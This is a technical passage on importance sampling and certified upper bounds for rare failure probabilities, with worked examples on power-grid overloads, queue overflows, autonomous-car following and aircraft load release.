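A Chebyshev bound for the self-normalized estimate never rose above zero here, so it could not be used to choose a policy. On eight real classification datasets, where the actions are labels and the correct label earns the reward, policies selected with the new bound had average rewards of 0.90 or 0.91. Some of the other bounds performed equally well on the larger datasets. For two datasets, every bound was useless at 99% confidence, and Kuzborskij and colleagues lowered the level to 95%.

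In these tasks, a good policy earns a reward most of the time. The margin is far too wide for rare failures. If the target and behaviour policies are identical, every weight is 1. With 10,000 decisions, V and U are then both 4/n, and ε at 99% confidence is about 0.095, or 500 times the μ of the two-sided example. The first step of the proof allows each replacement to change the reward by a full point, although nearly all runs have the same outcome.

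Kuzborskij and colleagues note that their concentration inequality is symmetrical and should in principle also give upper bounds. The bias step is harder to reverse because its exact form contains the term 1/(w* + Z₋ₖ), where w* is the weight of the one rewarded action and Z₋ₖ is the sum of the other weights. A lower bound on the value only requires that w* is not negative, but an upper bound requires an upper limit on w* so that this term is not too small. If the "reward" is a failure, this is again a limit on the weight of a failure that the tester may never have seen.

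### Moderate rewards and rare failures

Self-normalization works well when errors in the numerator and denominator cancel. If every action earned a reward of 1, the ordinary estimate would be the average weight, which varies from sample to sample, but the self-normalized estimate would be exactly 1. When rewards are moderate, a draw with an unusually large weight raises both the numerator and the denominator, so much of the error cancels. When failures are rare, the numerator depends on the failed runs and the denominator almost entirely on the safe ones, so little of the error cancels.

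For large n, the variance of the self-normalized estimate is approximately E_q[w²(f − μ)²]/n. Owen (2025), in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, explains that the best proposal is proportional to p(x)|f(x) − μ| and that even this one leaves some variance. The minimum for one draw is (E_p|f − μ|)². For a failure probability,

E_p|f − μ| = μ(1 − μ) + (1 − μ)μ = 2μ(1 − μ)

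Squaring this and dividing by μ² gives a minimum relative variance of 4(1 − μ)² for the self-normalized estimate, or about 4 for rare failures. The minimum for the ordinary estimate is zero. The self-normalized minimum falls to 1 for a reward that equals 1 in half of cases, and to 0.04 for a reward that equals 1 in 90% of cases.

A relative variance of 4 would still be very good for a rare event, since it means a relative error of 2% with 10,000 draws. Plain Monte Carlo has a relative variance of about 5,200 in the two-sided example. The best proposal puts half of its draws in the failure set and half among safe inputs, in the proportions of normal use, which makes it almost the same as a defensive mixture with a nominal share of one-half and an ideal surrogate. The ordinary estimate from the same draws has a relative variance of 1, so self-normalizing doubles the error. This happens because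 when chance produces 1% too many failures, it also produces 1% too few safe runs, and the ratio is wrong by about 2%.

A proposal aimed only at failures does much worse, because it estimates the sum of the weights badly. For the system that fails only at 4 and above, N(4,1) is an efficient proposal, and the ordinary estimate needs about 450 draws for a relative error of 10%. The self-normalized estimate needs about 890 million according to the variance formula, because its denominator depends on inputs below zero, which N(4,1) hardly ever samples. With 10,000 draws, the average weight is typically so low that the self-normalized estimate is about twice the true value. Block and Shetty's theorem for self-normalized estimates accounts for this by requiring the proposal to cover the nominal distribution as well as the failures.

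### Unknown normalizing constants

Sometimes self-normalization is the only option. For example, an engineer who uses Bayesian methods to infer the distribution of gusts from recorded data may know p only up to a constant factor. The ordinary estimate is then off by that factor, but in the self-normalized estimate the factor appears in both sums and cancels. An unknown constant factor in q cancels in the same way.

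Owen's 2025 paper shows how to remove the variance floor in this case by using two proposals. For a failure probability, the method estimates the unnormalized probability of failure, A, from a proposal aimed at failures, and the unnormalized probability of safe behaviour, C, from another aimed at safe inputs. It then solves (1 − μ)A = μC, which gives

μ̂ = A/(A + C)

If each proposal matches its part of the nominal distribution, the variance can come arbitrarily close to zero. But when failures are rare, the safe part is nearly the whole nominal distribution, which may be hard to sample. Owen's guarantees are also asymptotic.

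A tester can get a finite-sample upper bound on μ by dividing an upper bound on A by a lower bound on A + C, provided that the two error probabilities add up to at most δ. The unknown constant A + C is the mean of nonnegative weights, so truncating the weights gives a valid lower bound on it. But the upper bound on A still requires a limit on the unnormalized weights wherever a failure could occur.

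## Power-grid overloads with a known list of failure conditions

Engineers who can list every way a system fails can sometimes prove an upper limit on the importance weights before running any tests. *Importance sampling the union of rare events* (Owen, Maximov and Chertkov, 2017) did this for models of electricity grids and estimated a failure probability below 10⁻²² from 10,000 samples.

A transmission grid connects power plants, wind farms and consumers at nodes called buses. The power flowing along a line depends on the difference in voltage phase between its two ends, and too large a difference counts as a failure. Owen and colleagues use a common simplified model in which each phase difference is a linear function of the power entering or leaving at the buses. They also assume that random supply and demand follow a joint normal distribution. Each phase difference is then normally distributed,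 so one evaluation of the normal distribution function gives the probability that it exceeds its limit.

The grid fails if it exceeds at least one of J limits. Let Pⱼ be the probability of exceeding limit j, and let T, the union bound, be the sum of all the Pⱼ. T is never below the failure probability μ, but it can be too high because it counts each failure once for every limit exceeded. Correcting this exactly requires a formula with 2ᴶ − 1 terms, which is too many to compute when there are thousands of limits.

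### Correcting the sum by sampling

The method estimates the overcounting from random samples:

1. Pick one limit at random, with probability Pⱼ/T.
2. Draw x from the nominal distribution, conditional on exceeding that limit.
3. Count the limits exceeded at x, including the one picked. Call this number S.
4. Record T/S.

The estimate of μ is the average of the recorded values. Step 2 is easy for a normal distribution. The computer draws the component of x that matters for the chosen limit from the tail beyond that limit, so every sample is a failure. It draws the rest of x as usual.

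The recorded value is an ordinary importance weight. A point x that exceeds S limits can come from any of them, so its proposal density is the sum of S terms of the form (Pⱼ/T) · p(x)/Pⱼ. The Pⱼ cancel, which gives

q(x) = p(x) S/T

w(x) = p(x)/q(x) = T/S

Since S lies between 1 and J, every weight lies between T/J and T. The weight ceiling is T, which can be far below 1, whereas a defensive mixture that allows for failures anywhere can't have a ceiling below 1. Hoeffding's inequality then gives the certified upper bound

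U = estimate + T (1 − 1/J) √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

The margin is proportional to T, so about 23,000 samples are enough for a margin of 1% of T at 99% confidence, whether T is 10⁻³ or 10⁻²³.

T is an upper bound on μ that requires no samples and is certain to hold, so the analyst can report the smaller of U and T. In the two-sided Gaussian example, the two failure conditions, X ≥ 4 and X ≤ −3.6, can't both hold, so S is always 1 and T equals μ exactly. An analyst who knows both conditions gets the bound of 1.91 × 10⁻⁴ without running a test.

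### Three overlapping limits

Suppose three lines exceed their limits with probabilities of 5, 3 and 2 in a million, so T is 10 in a million. The analyst does not know how often the lines fail together. In fact, the probability is 5 in a million that exactly one line exceeds its limit, 1 in a million that exactly two do, and 1 in a million that all three do, so the true μ is 7 in a million.

| Limits exceeded | Probability in normal use | Share of samples | Recorded value |
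|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 in a million | 50% | 10 in a million |
| Two | 1 in a million | 20% | 5 in a million |
| Three | 1 in a million | 30% | 3.33 in a million |

The average recorded value is 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 in a million, which equals the true failure probability. With 10,000 samples, the Hoeffding margin at 99% confidence is 0.1 in a million, so the bound is typically about 7.1 in a million. From 10,000 plain Monte Carlo runs, the exact binomial bound can't be lower than 460 in a million. If all the probabilities were a billion times smaller, the importance-sampling bound would be a billion times lower with the same number of samples, but the plain Monte Carlo bound would not improve.

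### Results for two grids

Owen and colleagues tested the method on models of the Polish grid at its winter peak and of a large part of the European grid. The Polish model has 2,383 buses, 326 of them with random power, and 5,772 phase limits. The European model has 509 random buses and 7,936 limits. Each estimate used 10,000 samples. The last column gives the 99% Hoeffding margin calculated from their results.

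| Grid | Largest allowed phase difference | Sum T | Estimate of μ | Relative error | Margin divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 45° | 4.2 × 10⁻²³ | 3.7 × 10⁻²³ | 0.24% | 1.7% |
| Polish | 36° | 2.9 × 10⁻¹² | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² | 0.22% | 1.7% |
| Polish | 30° | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.24% | 1.7% |
| Polish | 25.7° | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.27% | 1.8% |
| European | 90° | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 3.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0 | 1.5% |
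| European | 60° | 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.005% | 1.5% |
| European | 45° | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.18% | 1.6% |
| European | 36° | 4.1 × 10⁻³ | 2.9 × 10⁻³ | 0.35% | 2.1% |

The margin hardly changes over 20 orders of magnitude. Plain Monte Carlo would need more than 10²³ runs to certify the probability in the first row. An empirical Bernstein bound would roughly halve the margin there, because the recorded values vary little.

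Sampling improved on T by at most about 30%, in the last row. For the European grid at 60° and 90°, T is lower than the Hoeffding bound, so it is the better certificate. At 90°, no sample exceeded more than one limit, so every recorded value was T and the estimated error was zero. Missing the overlaps makes the estimate of μ too high, which is safe when the goal is an upper bound. In three other grids, a single limit accounted for nearly all of T, so μ had to lie in the narrow range between the probability of exceeding that limit and T.

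These certificates apply only to the assumed model. If every fluctuation had a standard deviation 10% larger than assumed, the most likely violation in the first row would become about 5,000 times as likely, an error far larger than the sampling margin of 1.7%. Some grid planners therefore do not assume a known distribution. *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance-Constrained Optimal Power Flow using Relative Entropy* (2025) guards against the worst distribution within a set defined by relative entropy.

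### When the limits overlap heavily

A margin that is small compared with T can still be large compared with μ, because T can be up to J times μ. In one of Owen and colleagues' tests, 360 limits are arranged in a circle, each six standard deviations from the mean, and T is about 23 times μ. With 1,000 samples, the 99% Hoeffding bound is about twice μ and the empirical Bernstein bound is about 1.4 times μ.

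Computer scientists have used the same sampling scheme since at least 1983, when Karp and Luby applied it to counting problems. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) gives a sample size that guarantees a relative error of at most ε for any pattern of overlaps:

n = (4J/ε²) ln(2/δ)

For the Polish grid, a relative error of 10% at 99% confidence would take about 12 million samples in the worst case, no matter how rare failures are.

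Lukashevich and Maximov (2021), in *Power Grid Reliability Estimation via Adaptive Importance Sampling*, constructed a harder example with 1,500 limits. Of these, 1,499 are nearly identical and one lies on the opposite side. Each limit is violated with nearly the same probability P, so μ is about 2P. The sampler picks the lone limit about once in 1,500 draws. About half of all experiments with 1,000 samples never pick it, and their estimate is about P, half the true value. The Hoeffding bound remains valid, but at 99% confidence it is about 73P.

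Adjusting the probability xⱼ of picking each limit as results come in can reduce the variance. On a 30-bus test grid with μ = 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 200 samples, this cut the standard deviation from about 11% of the estimate to less than 1%. But with adjusted probabilities, a point that exceeds only limit j has a weight of Pⱼ/xⱼ. The average of these ratios, weighted by xⱼ, is T, so the largest is at least T. Without further knowledge of the overlaps, the adjustment can therefore raise the ceiling on the weights that a certificate has to use, but cannot lower it.

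The listed conditions can include cases that don't lead to failure. Suppose a detailed simulator shows a blackout in only some of the cases where the grid exceeds a limit. The analyst can record T/S for a blackout and zero otherwise, and the recorded values still can't exceed T. If none of n samples leads to a blackout, the 99% bound is about 4.6T/n. The list then defines an outer set. Testers can also try to learn such a set from data, as in the driving tests below.

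### Bounding a large queue with a smaller one

Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny (2012), in *Coupling and Importance Sampling for Statistical Model Checking*, obtain a similar ceiling for Markov chains, systems that move randomly between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In their main example, customers pass through two queues in turn, and the question is whether the total number of customers reaches N before both queues are empty.

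If the analyst knew the probability of overflow from every state, the zero-variance proposal would follow directly. Barbot and colleagues replace these unknown probabilities with those of a smaller model, which software can solve numerically. The smaller model keeps customers waiting in the first queue whenever the second holds R customers, so it has far fewer states. Let v(s) be its overflow probability from the state that corresponds to s. The proposal changes the probability of each step from s to s′ to

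p′(s, s′) = p(s, s′) · v(s′)/v(s)

The importance weight of the step is v(s)/v(s′). Over a whole run, the intermediate values cancel, and v is 1 at overflow, so every run that overflows has a weight of exactly v(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every other run counts as zero. Because there are only two possible outcomes, the exact binomial bound applies again. The analyst computes it for the proportion of runs that overflow and multiplies it by v(s₀). Barbot and colleagues call the resulting interval a "true" confidence interval because it doesn't rely on a normal approximation.

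The new probabilities must not add up to more than 1, so every state s has to satisfy

Σ p(s, s′) v(s′) ≤ v(s)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. If the sum falls short of v(s), the proposal uses the remaining probability to end the run as safe. The condition means that one step of the large model cannot raise v on average. Applied step by step, it also proves that the true overflow probability is at most v(s₀), which plays the same role here as T does for the grid. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (2025) builds on conditions of this kind, which can bound a failure probability without sampling.

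If the condition fails at some state, the analyst can rescale the probabilities there, but the weight of an overflowing run can then be any number from v(s₀) upwards, with no upper bound.

Checking the inequality at every state of a huge model would be impractical, so Barbot and colleagues prove it with a coupling argument. It has two parts:

1. Run two copies of the smaller model with the same random arrivals and departures. One copy starts with at least as many customers in total and at least as many in the first queue. Both relations continue to hold after every event, so this copy overflows whenever the other does, and its v is at least as high.
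2. Compare one step of the large model with the same step of the smaller one. They differ only when a customer leaves a second queue that holds more than R. The total is then the same in both, but the smaller model has one more customer in the first queue. By the first part, its v is at least as high.

Averaged over its own steps, the smaller model's v stays exactly constant, so the large model's average cannot be higher than v(s).

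For N = 5,000, the large model has 25 million states, and a standard numerical tool had not finished after 12 hours. The coupling method took about 70 minutes and estimated a probability of 7.1 × 10⁻¹³⁰, with a confidence interval 1.2 × 10⁻¹³⁰ wide. In another test, the first queue could grow without limit, and the target was for the second to reach 1,000 customers before it emptied. The value of v(s₀) was 3.24 × 10⁻¹⁷⁷, and about 1.2% of 3,000 runs reached the target. The exact binomial upper bound on that proportion is about 1.8% at 99% confidence, so the certified upper bound on the probability is about 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹.

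The smaller model also has to be a good approximation. When Barbot and colleagues estimated the probability that the second queue would fill before the first, v(s₀) was far above the true probability, and they found no better reduction. In *Importance Sampling for Model Checking of Continuous Time Markov Chains*, Barbot, Haddad and Picaronny later extended the approach to questions that involve time limits.

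*Path-ZVA* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2018) avoids the need for such a proof in models of repairable equipment. It approximates the failure probability from each state using the most likely routes to failure, which a graph algorithm finds automatically. Under its assumptions, the relative error stays bounded as failures become rarer. But the approximation need not satisfy the inequality, and the confidence intervals rely on the central limit theorem.

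### What a neural controller does not provide

*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* lists three things the union method needs for each set: its size, a way to sample from it, and a test of whether a given point belongs to it. For failures, the size is the probability Pⱼ. A simulator of a neural collision-avoidance system provides only the test. It can test whether a given sequence of gusts brings two aircraft too close at the 40th second, but it doesn't show how likely such sequences are or how to draw one directly. Which sequences do this depends on the network's responses, and there is usually no formula for them that an analyst could integrate.

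The coupling method needs a smaller model that is provably at least as likely to fail as the full model from every state. For queues, the proof relies on the rule that more customers never make an overflow less likely. A similar rule is hard to prove for a neural controller, because the controller may react differently in two states that the smaller model treats as one.

Exact probabilities are not always necessary. *A faster FPRAS for #NFA* (2023), for example, uses a version of Karp and Luby's scheme with only approximate set sizes. For a certificate, proven upper bounds on the Pⱼ are enough if the analyst can still sample exactly beyond each overload limit. Replacing the Pⱼ with these bounds can only raise the average recorded value, so U remains valid.

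However, the list of conditions has to be complete. If an analyst of the two-sided Gaussian example listed only X ≥ 4, every sample would return the same value, so the variance would be zero even though the estimate was far below μ.

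## Driving tests with a learned outer set

Engineers who have no list of failure conditions may be able to learn a substitute from test results. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) introduced Deep-PrAE, a method that does this for black-box systems such as the driving software of autonomous cars. Deep-PrAE first uses simulator runs to build an outer set, which should contain every failure but may also contain safe inputs. It then estimates the probability of that set by importance sampling. This probability is at least μ if the set contains every failure, so an accurate estimate of it should not be below μ. The estimate can be too low if the set misses some failures, which Deep-PrAE rules out by assuming that the system is monotone.

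### Building the outer set

Orthogonal monotonicity, which Bousquet's method also assumes, implies that if a run is safe, so is every input that is no higher in any coordinate. If lower values of some coordinate are more dangerous, the tester can reverse its sign.

The monotone hull is the set of points that must be safe given the safe runs, so all failures lie outside it. With two inputs, safe runs at (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) give a hull with a staircase-shaped edge. The point (1.5, 1.5) must be safe because it lies below (2, 2), but (2.5, 2.5) does not lie below any of the three runs and may fail.

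A tester could use the region outside the hull as the outer set, an option that Arief and colleagues call the lazy learner. But each step of the staircase may then need its own component in the proposal. The appendix to *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* proves that the number of components can be arbitrarily large even if the true failure set has a straight edge and a single most likely failure. Deep-PrAE therefore smooths the edge with a neural network:

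1. Train a classifier g on the safe and failed runs, so that a higher score g(x) means that x is more likely to fail.
2. Find κ, the lowest score of any input outside the hull.
3. Define the outer set as all inputs with a score of at least κ.

With F as the failure set and H as the hull, this gives

F ⊂ {x outside H} ⊂ {x : g(x) ≥ κ}

The first step follows from monotonicity and the second from the choice of κ. A badly trained classifier can make the outer set too large but cannot exclude a failure from it. In one experiment, the network classified only about 77% of inputs correctly before the threshold was lowered.

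Similarly, the inputs at or above the observed failures form an inner set whose probability is at most μ. The appendix describes a version of Deep-PrAE that estimates this probability, so a tester can bound μ from below as well as above.

### Finding the dominating points

In the second stage, Deep-PrAE looks for the dominating points of the outer set, which are the most likely points in its different parts. The rate function I measures how unlikely a point is. For a normal distribution with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, it is

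I(x) = ½ (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m)

or half the squared distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. In the two-sided Gaussian example, I is 8 at the right-hand dominating point, 4, and 6.48 at the left-hand one, −3.6.

The algorithm finds the point a with the lowest I in the outer set and draws a boundary through it. If the inputs are independent with equal variances, the boundary is perpendicular to the line from the mean to a. The algorithm then removes everything on the far side of the boundary and repeats the search on what is left. It stops when nothing is left, so the half-spaces beyond the boundaries cover the whole outer set.

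Each search looks for the most likely point in a region defined by a neural network. In a network of ReLU units, each unit outputs its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. A binary variable for each unit can record which case applies, and once these variables are fixed, the network is a linear function. A mixed-integer solver can therefore find the most likely point and prove that no other point in the region is more likely. This proof matters because an ordinary local search could miss a dominating point.

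A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ patterns of active and inactive units, and each pattern contributes at most one dominating point. One network in the experiments has 22 hidden units, which gives a limit of about 4.2 million points, so the search is guaranteed to end but may not be quick.

### Why the weights have a ceiling

The proposal is a mixture with one component for each dominating point aⱼ, and component j supplies a share αⱼ of the draws. For normal inputs, component j is the nominal distribution shifted to have mean aⱼ. In general, its density is p(x) exp(sⱼ·x − λ(sⱼ)), where λ(s) = log E_p[exp(s·X)]. The vector sⱼ sets the direction and strength of the shift and satisfies sⱼ·aⱼ − λ(sⱼ) = I(aⱼ).

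The weight of a point x is one divided by a sum over all components. Dropping all the terms except one can only raise it:

w(x) = 1 / Σₖ αₖ exp(sₖ·x − λ(sₖ)) ≤ exp(λ(sⱼ) − sⱼ·x)/αⱼ

If x lies beyond the boundary through aⱼ, then sⱼ·x is at least sⱼ·aⱼ, and so

w(x) ≤ exp(−I(aⱼ))/αⱼ

Every point in the outer set lies beyond at least one boundary, so the largest of these weight limits is a ceiling W on the weights throughout the set. If the outer set is valid, W also applies to every failure. Weights outside the set may be enormous, but they don't matter because points there count as zero.

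The shares affect the ceiling. With equal shares in the two-sided example, the limit is about 0.0007 on the right and 0.0031 on the left, so W is 0.0031. Shares proportional to exp(−I(aⱼ)) make the limits equal and lower W to 0.0019. W is then the sum of exp(−I(aⱼ)) over all the dominating points, so it can grow with their number.

When the boundary is curved, an outer set with more sides fits it more closely but needs more components. Arief and colleagues include a ball among their test problems. If the safe inputs form a disc centred on the mean with a radius of four standard deviations, every point on its edge is a dominating point. An outer set with a flat-sided boundary inside the disc has only a finite number of them. With eight equal sides, W is about 26 times μ, and with sixteen it falls to about 22 times μ because the boundary follows the circle more closely. With 32 sides it rises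 to about 35 times μ, because the extra components raise W by more than the closer fit lowers it.

### From an efficiency guarantee to an upper bound

Arief and colleagues prove that Deep-PrAE has what they call a "relaxed efficiency certificate". This means that

P(estimate < (1 − ε)μ) ≤ δ

for a number of tests that grows at most polynomially in log(1/μ). The logarithm is about 14 for a failure probability of one in a million and about 55 for one of 10⁻²⁴, so extremely rare failures need not require an extreme number of tests. The certificate is "relaxed" because it allows the estimate to be too high.

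This result describes how the required number of draws, n, grows, but it doesn't give the tester a number to report. The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which requires n to be at least R/(δε²), where R is the relative variance of a single weighted result. In the two-sided example with equal shares, R is about 6.3, so an ε of 10% at 99% confidence takes about 63,000 draws. But a tester would normally have to estimate R from the data.

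Because the weights have a ceiling, W, the tester can compute a certified upper bound. Once the outer set and the proposal are fixed, the tester makes fresh draws and applies the empirical Bernstein bound to the weighted results, which lie between 0 and W. In the two-sided example, if the tester knows where both tails begin, 10,000 draws with equal shares typically give a 99% upper bound of 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, when the true μ is 1.91 × 10⁻⁴. The last term of the bound is 4 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 0.0025 for the defensive mixture that drew half its tests from the nominal distribution.

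Usually the tester has to learn where the tails begin. Suppose the tester knows only that moving further from zero in either direction never makes a failing input safe, and has safe runs at 3.5 and −3.3. The outer set is then all inputs above 3.5 or below −3.3, with a total probability of 7.2 × 10⁻⁴. Deep-PrAE estimates this probability, so more draws in the second stage cannot bring the result closer to μ.

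The second stage uses only the classifier to decide whether a draw counts. If the tester also runs the simulator on these draws and counts only actual failures, the bound is much tighter. It still holds because every failure lies in the outer set.

| Two-sided example, 10,000 draws in the second stage | Typical 99% upper bound | Bound divided by μ |
|---|---|---|
| Both tails known | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 |
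| Learned outer set, all of it counted as failing | at least 7.2 × 10⁻⁴ | at least 3.8 |
| Learned outer set, simulator run on every draw | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 |

The ceiling also falls as μ falls. For a single flat boundary with μ = 4 × 10⁻²⁴, W is about 25 times μ, so with 30,000 draws the last term of the bound is about 1% of μ. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 10²⁴ runs without a failure to certify a probability that low.

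### What the experiments found

Arief and colleagues first tested the methods on a two-dimensional problem in which μ was as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴, with 30,000 samples per method. The simplest version of the cross-entropy method, which fits a single normal distribution, underestimated μ by about 50% while reporting a relative error below 5%. A proposal that covers only one of two equally likely failure regions would produce an error of this size. Multilevel splitting underestimated μ by 30% to 40%. Deep-PrAE avoided such underestimates.

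The appendix adds a random walk of ten normal steps that fails if its running total ever exceeds 11. This problem is monotone because raising any step can only raise the totals. Deep-PrAE divided 30,000 samples between its two stages. Its estimates were all above μ, by a factor of up to 2.5, with relative errors below 5%. The best reported split put 17,500 samples into the first stage, which gave a tighter outer set.

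Plain Monte Carlo had a relative error of 15% after a million runs, which implies μ was about 4.4 × 10⁻⁵. At that failure probability, 30,000 plain runs produce one or two failures on average, and their 99% exact binomial bound is at least 3.5 times μ. Deep-PrAE's advantage over plain testing is therefore modest here, and its estimate is not a certified bound. An analyst who can read the formula for the walk can do better than either method by adding up the probabilities that the total exceeds 11 after one step, two steps and so on, which gives an upper bound without any sampling. If the steps have a variance of 1 or less, this bound is at most 1.8 times μ.

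It is also doubtful that the random-walk experiment met the theorem's conditions. The first-stage tests drew each of the ten steps uniformly between −4 and 4. To clear any walk whose steps are all positive, the tester needs a safe test whose steps are also all positive, and only about one test in 170,000 is like that. With 17,500 tests, there is about a 90% chance of having none. The hull then clears none of the all-positive walks, which have a total probability of 1/1,024, more than 20 times μ. A strict outer set would have to include them, so its probability could not be within a factor of 2.5 of μ. The experiment probably set the threshold less strictly than the theorem requires.

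The other example in the appendix has six independent inputs, and a failure occurs if their sum exceeds 140. Three inputs are exponential and three have heavy-tailed generalized Pareto distributions. Deep-PrAE converts each input to a standard normal variable with

Yᵢ = Φ⁻¹(Fᵢ(Xᵢ))

where Fᵢ is the input's cumulative distribution function and Φ is the standard normal one. This preserves the order of values in each coordinate, so a monotone failure set remains monotone. It also lets the search for dominating points use the squared distance, which the commercial solver Gurobi can handle.

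A reference estimate from 100 million plain runs put μ at 1.23 × 10⁻⁵. The other methods had up to 500,000 samples:

| Method | Estimate | Difference from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Deep-PrAE | 1.77 × 10⁻⁵ | 44% too high |
| Multilevel splitting | 0.63 × 10⁻⁵ | 48% too low |
| Cross-entropy | 0.42 × 10⁻⁵ | 66% too low |

In about 85% of failures, one of the three heavy-tailed inputs exceeds 140 by itself, so there are three main routes to failure. A method that concentrates on only some of them will miss part of μ. With this many runs, plain Monte Carlo should have a relative error of about 40%. All three methods had relative errors more than 93% lower than that, so the two whose estimates were far too low seemed accurate to within about 3%.

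### Braking behind another car

In the driving tests, an autonomous car follows a lead car with a human driver. The lead car changes its acceleration at random every four seconds, and each run has 15 of these changes. The following car uses the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for car-following. Its acceleration is

a · (1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²)

but never below −d, the limit of its brakes. Here v is its speed, v₀ = 30 m/s is its speed on an open road, s is the gap to the lead car and s* is the gap it wants. The desired gap is 2 m plus 1.5 seconds of travel, with an extra allowance if the car is approaching the one ahead.

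A single parameter γ controls how rare crashes are. The car can accelerate or brake at up to 2γ m/s², so raising γ from 1 to 2 doubles how hard it can brake. In one example, the lead car brakes repeatedly, eventually harder than the following car can, and they collide after 23 seconds.

Deep-PrAE requires that lowering the lead car's acceleration never makes driving safer. The evidence for this is a set of plots in the appendix, each varying two of the first five inputs. The crash regions look monotone at both values of γ. The plots cover 10 of the 105 possible pairs of inputs, each at one setting of the other 13.

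A braking calculation gives reason for doubt. Suppose both cars are travelling at speed v when the lead car brakes at 4 m/s², and the following car can brake at only 2 m/s². Even if the following car reacts at once, it needs v²/8 metres more than the lead car to stop. At 20 m/s, this is 50 m, but the model's usual gap is only about 36 m, so the cars collide. At 5 m/s, the extra distance is about 3 m and the gap is 9.5 m. A lead car that slows down gradually before braking hard can be safer to follow than one that brakes hard from full speed, even though its acceleration is never higher than the other's. If such runs are common enough under the nominal distribution, the hull may classify some runs as safe even though they crash.

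### When monotonicity fails

The two-sided Gaussian example is not monotone, so a safe run just below 4 causes the left-hand failure region to be wrongly classified as safe, and the dominating-point search is then exact for the wrong set. Unlike the misses in a badly aimed second stage, this mistake can show up in the first-stage data, because a failure that lies below a safe run in every coordinate disproves monotonicity. With 100 uniform tests between −5 and 5, the chance that none falls in the left-hand failure region, at −3.6 or below, is less than one in a million. Testing a wide range of inputs, including unlikely ones, is therefore a useful check on monotonicity.

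The check is weaker for small failure regions. If the system also fails in the 0.0004-wide interval around 0.2 that the half-and-half mixture almost never hit, even 10,000 uniform tests would miss that interval about two-thirds of the time. The check also weakens as inputs are added. With 15 inputs, the chance that one random run lies below another on every input is about 1 in 32,768, so few pairs of runs can contradict the assumption.

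*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* allows one exception to monotonicity, in which the failure region contains pockets of safe inputs. A safe run in such a pocket would wrongly mark the failures below it as safe, so the modified method discards every safe run that lies above an observed failure. If the pockets are far enough from the edge of the failure region, the outer set is valid with probability at least 1 − δ after sufficiently many first-stage tests. The tester has to add this δ to the error probability of the second stage.

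With this repair, the upper bound in the two-sided example is valid but useless. Once a test fails near −5, the method discards the safe runs above it, including all those between −3.6 and 4. No safe runs are left to form a hull, so the bound is 1. A tester who knows danger increases in both directions can instead treat distance above zero and distance below zero as two separate inputs, each of which is monotone.

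**Many inputs.** Even if monotonicity holds, the hull may cover very little. The appendix gives a limit on how far the lazy learner's edge can lie from the true one. For n₁ uniform tests in a d-dimensional box with sides of length M, the hull contains, with probability at least 1 − δ, every point that stays safe when all its coordinates rise by

t = 3M · ((ln n₁ + ln(1/δ))/n₁)^(1/d)

With 10,000 tests and 99% confidence, t is 11% of the side of the box for two inputs and 80% for five. With six or more, it exceeds the side, so the limit no longer guarantees anything. For the driving model's 15 inputs, reducing t to 10% of the side would take about 10²⁴ tests. The upper bound remains valid with any number of first-stage tests, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will be close to μ.

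### A surrogate model for releasing a load from an aircraft

Some simulators report how close a run came to failing, and the tester can use this score instead of monotonicity. Auffray, Barbillon and Marin (2011), in *Bounding rare event probabilities in computer experiments*, fit a Gaussian process to such a score and use the fit to bound the probability that a load released from an aircraft hits the aircraft. Their case study has 26 uncontrolled variables, and a negative score means a collision.

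Let m(x) be the predicted score at input x and σ(x) its standard deviation. The outer set contains the inputs whose score could plausibly be below the failure threshold ρ:

m(x) < ρ + κσ(x)

where κ here is a safety margin, for example 3. The tester draws fresh inputs from the nominal distribution and keeps only those in the outer set. If the outer set has probability P, every failure among the kept draws has a weight of exactly P. The exact binomial bound on the fraction that fail, multiplied by P, is then a valid bound on the probability of failures inside the outer set. The tester can estimate P very accurately because this does not require the simulator.

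Sampling this way also works for a monotone hull. In the two-sided example with safe runs at 3.5 and −3.3, about 27% of draws from the outer set would fail, and 10,000 draws would give a 99% bound of about 1.98 × 10⁻⁴, which is tighter than the 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ from the mixture.

Deep-PrAE treats the probability of failures outside the outer set as zero. Auffray and colleagues instead calculate its average, c, under the Gaussian process. By Markov's inequality, the true value exceeds c/β with probability at most β. If b is the binomial bound with error probability α, the full bound is

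U = bP + c/β

with confidence 1 − α − β. The second term makes the cost of missed failures explicit, but its probability statement treats the simulator's output as a random draw from the fitted Gaussian process. For a fixed simulator, the bound need not have its stated coverage over repeated experiments.

The first test used a function of two variables with a failure probability of 4.72 × 10⁻⁴ and a budget of 100 runs, half for fitting the model and half for testing. It compared three ways of choosing the fitting runs, with 100 repetitions of each, and every 98% bound was above the true value. The average bound was 1.7 × 10⁻³ when the fitting runs were spread evenly over the input space and 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ with the best of the three, which places some of the runs where they most reduce the uncertainty about failures. If none of 100 plain runs failed, the exact 98% binomial bound would be 0.038.

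For the aircraft, each release condition had a budget of 2,000 simulated trajectories. In one intermediate-risk condition, the method gave an upper bound of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ with an error probability of the same size. A separate set of 10,000 plain runs had no collisions, which gives a looser bound of 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ at 90% confidence.

The bound of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ matches what the formula gives if none of the 1,000 second-stage runs ended in a collision. The fitted model had implied about 168 collisions on average. This overestimate was in the safe direction, but it suggests that the model described the simulator poorly. The bound also requires c to be no more than a few in a trillion, so it relies on the model's predictions far into the tails.

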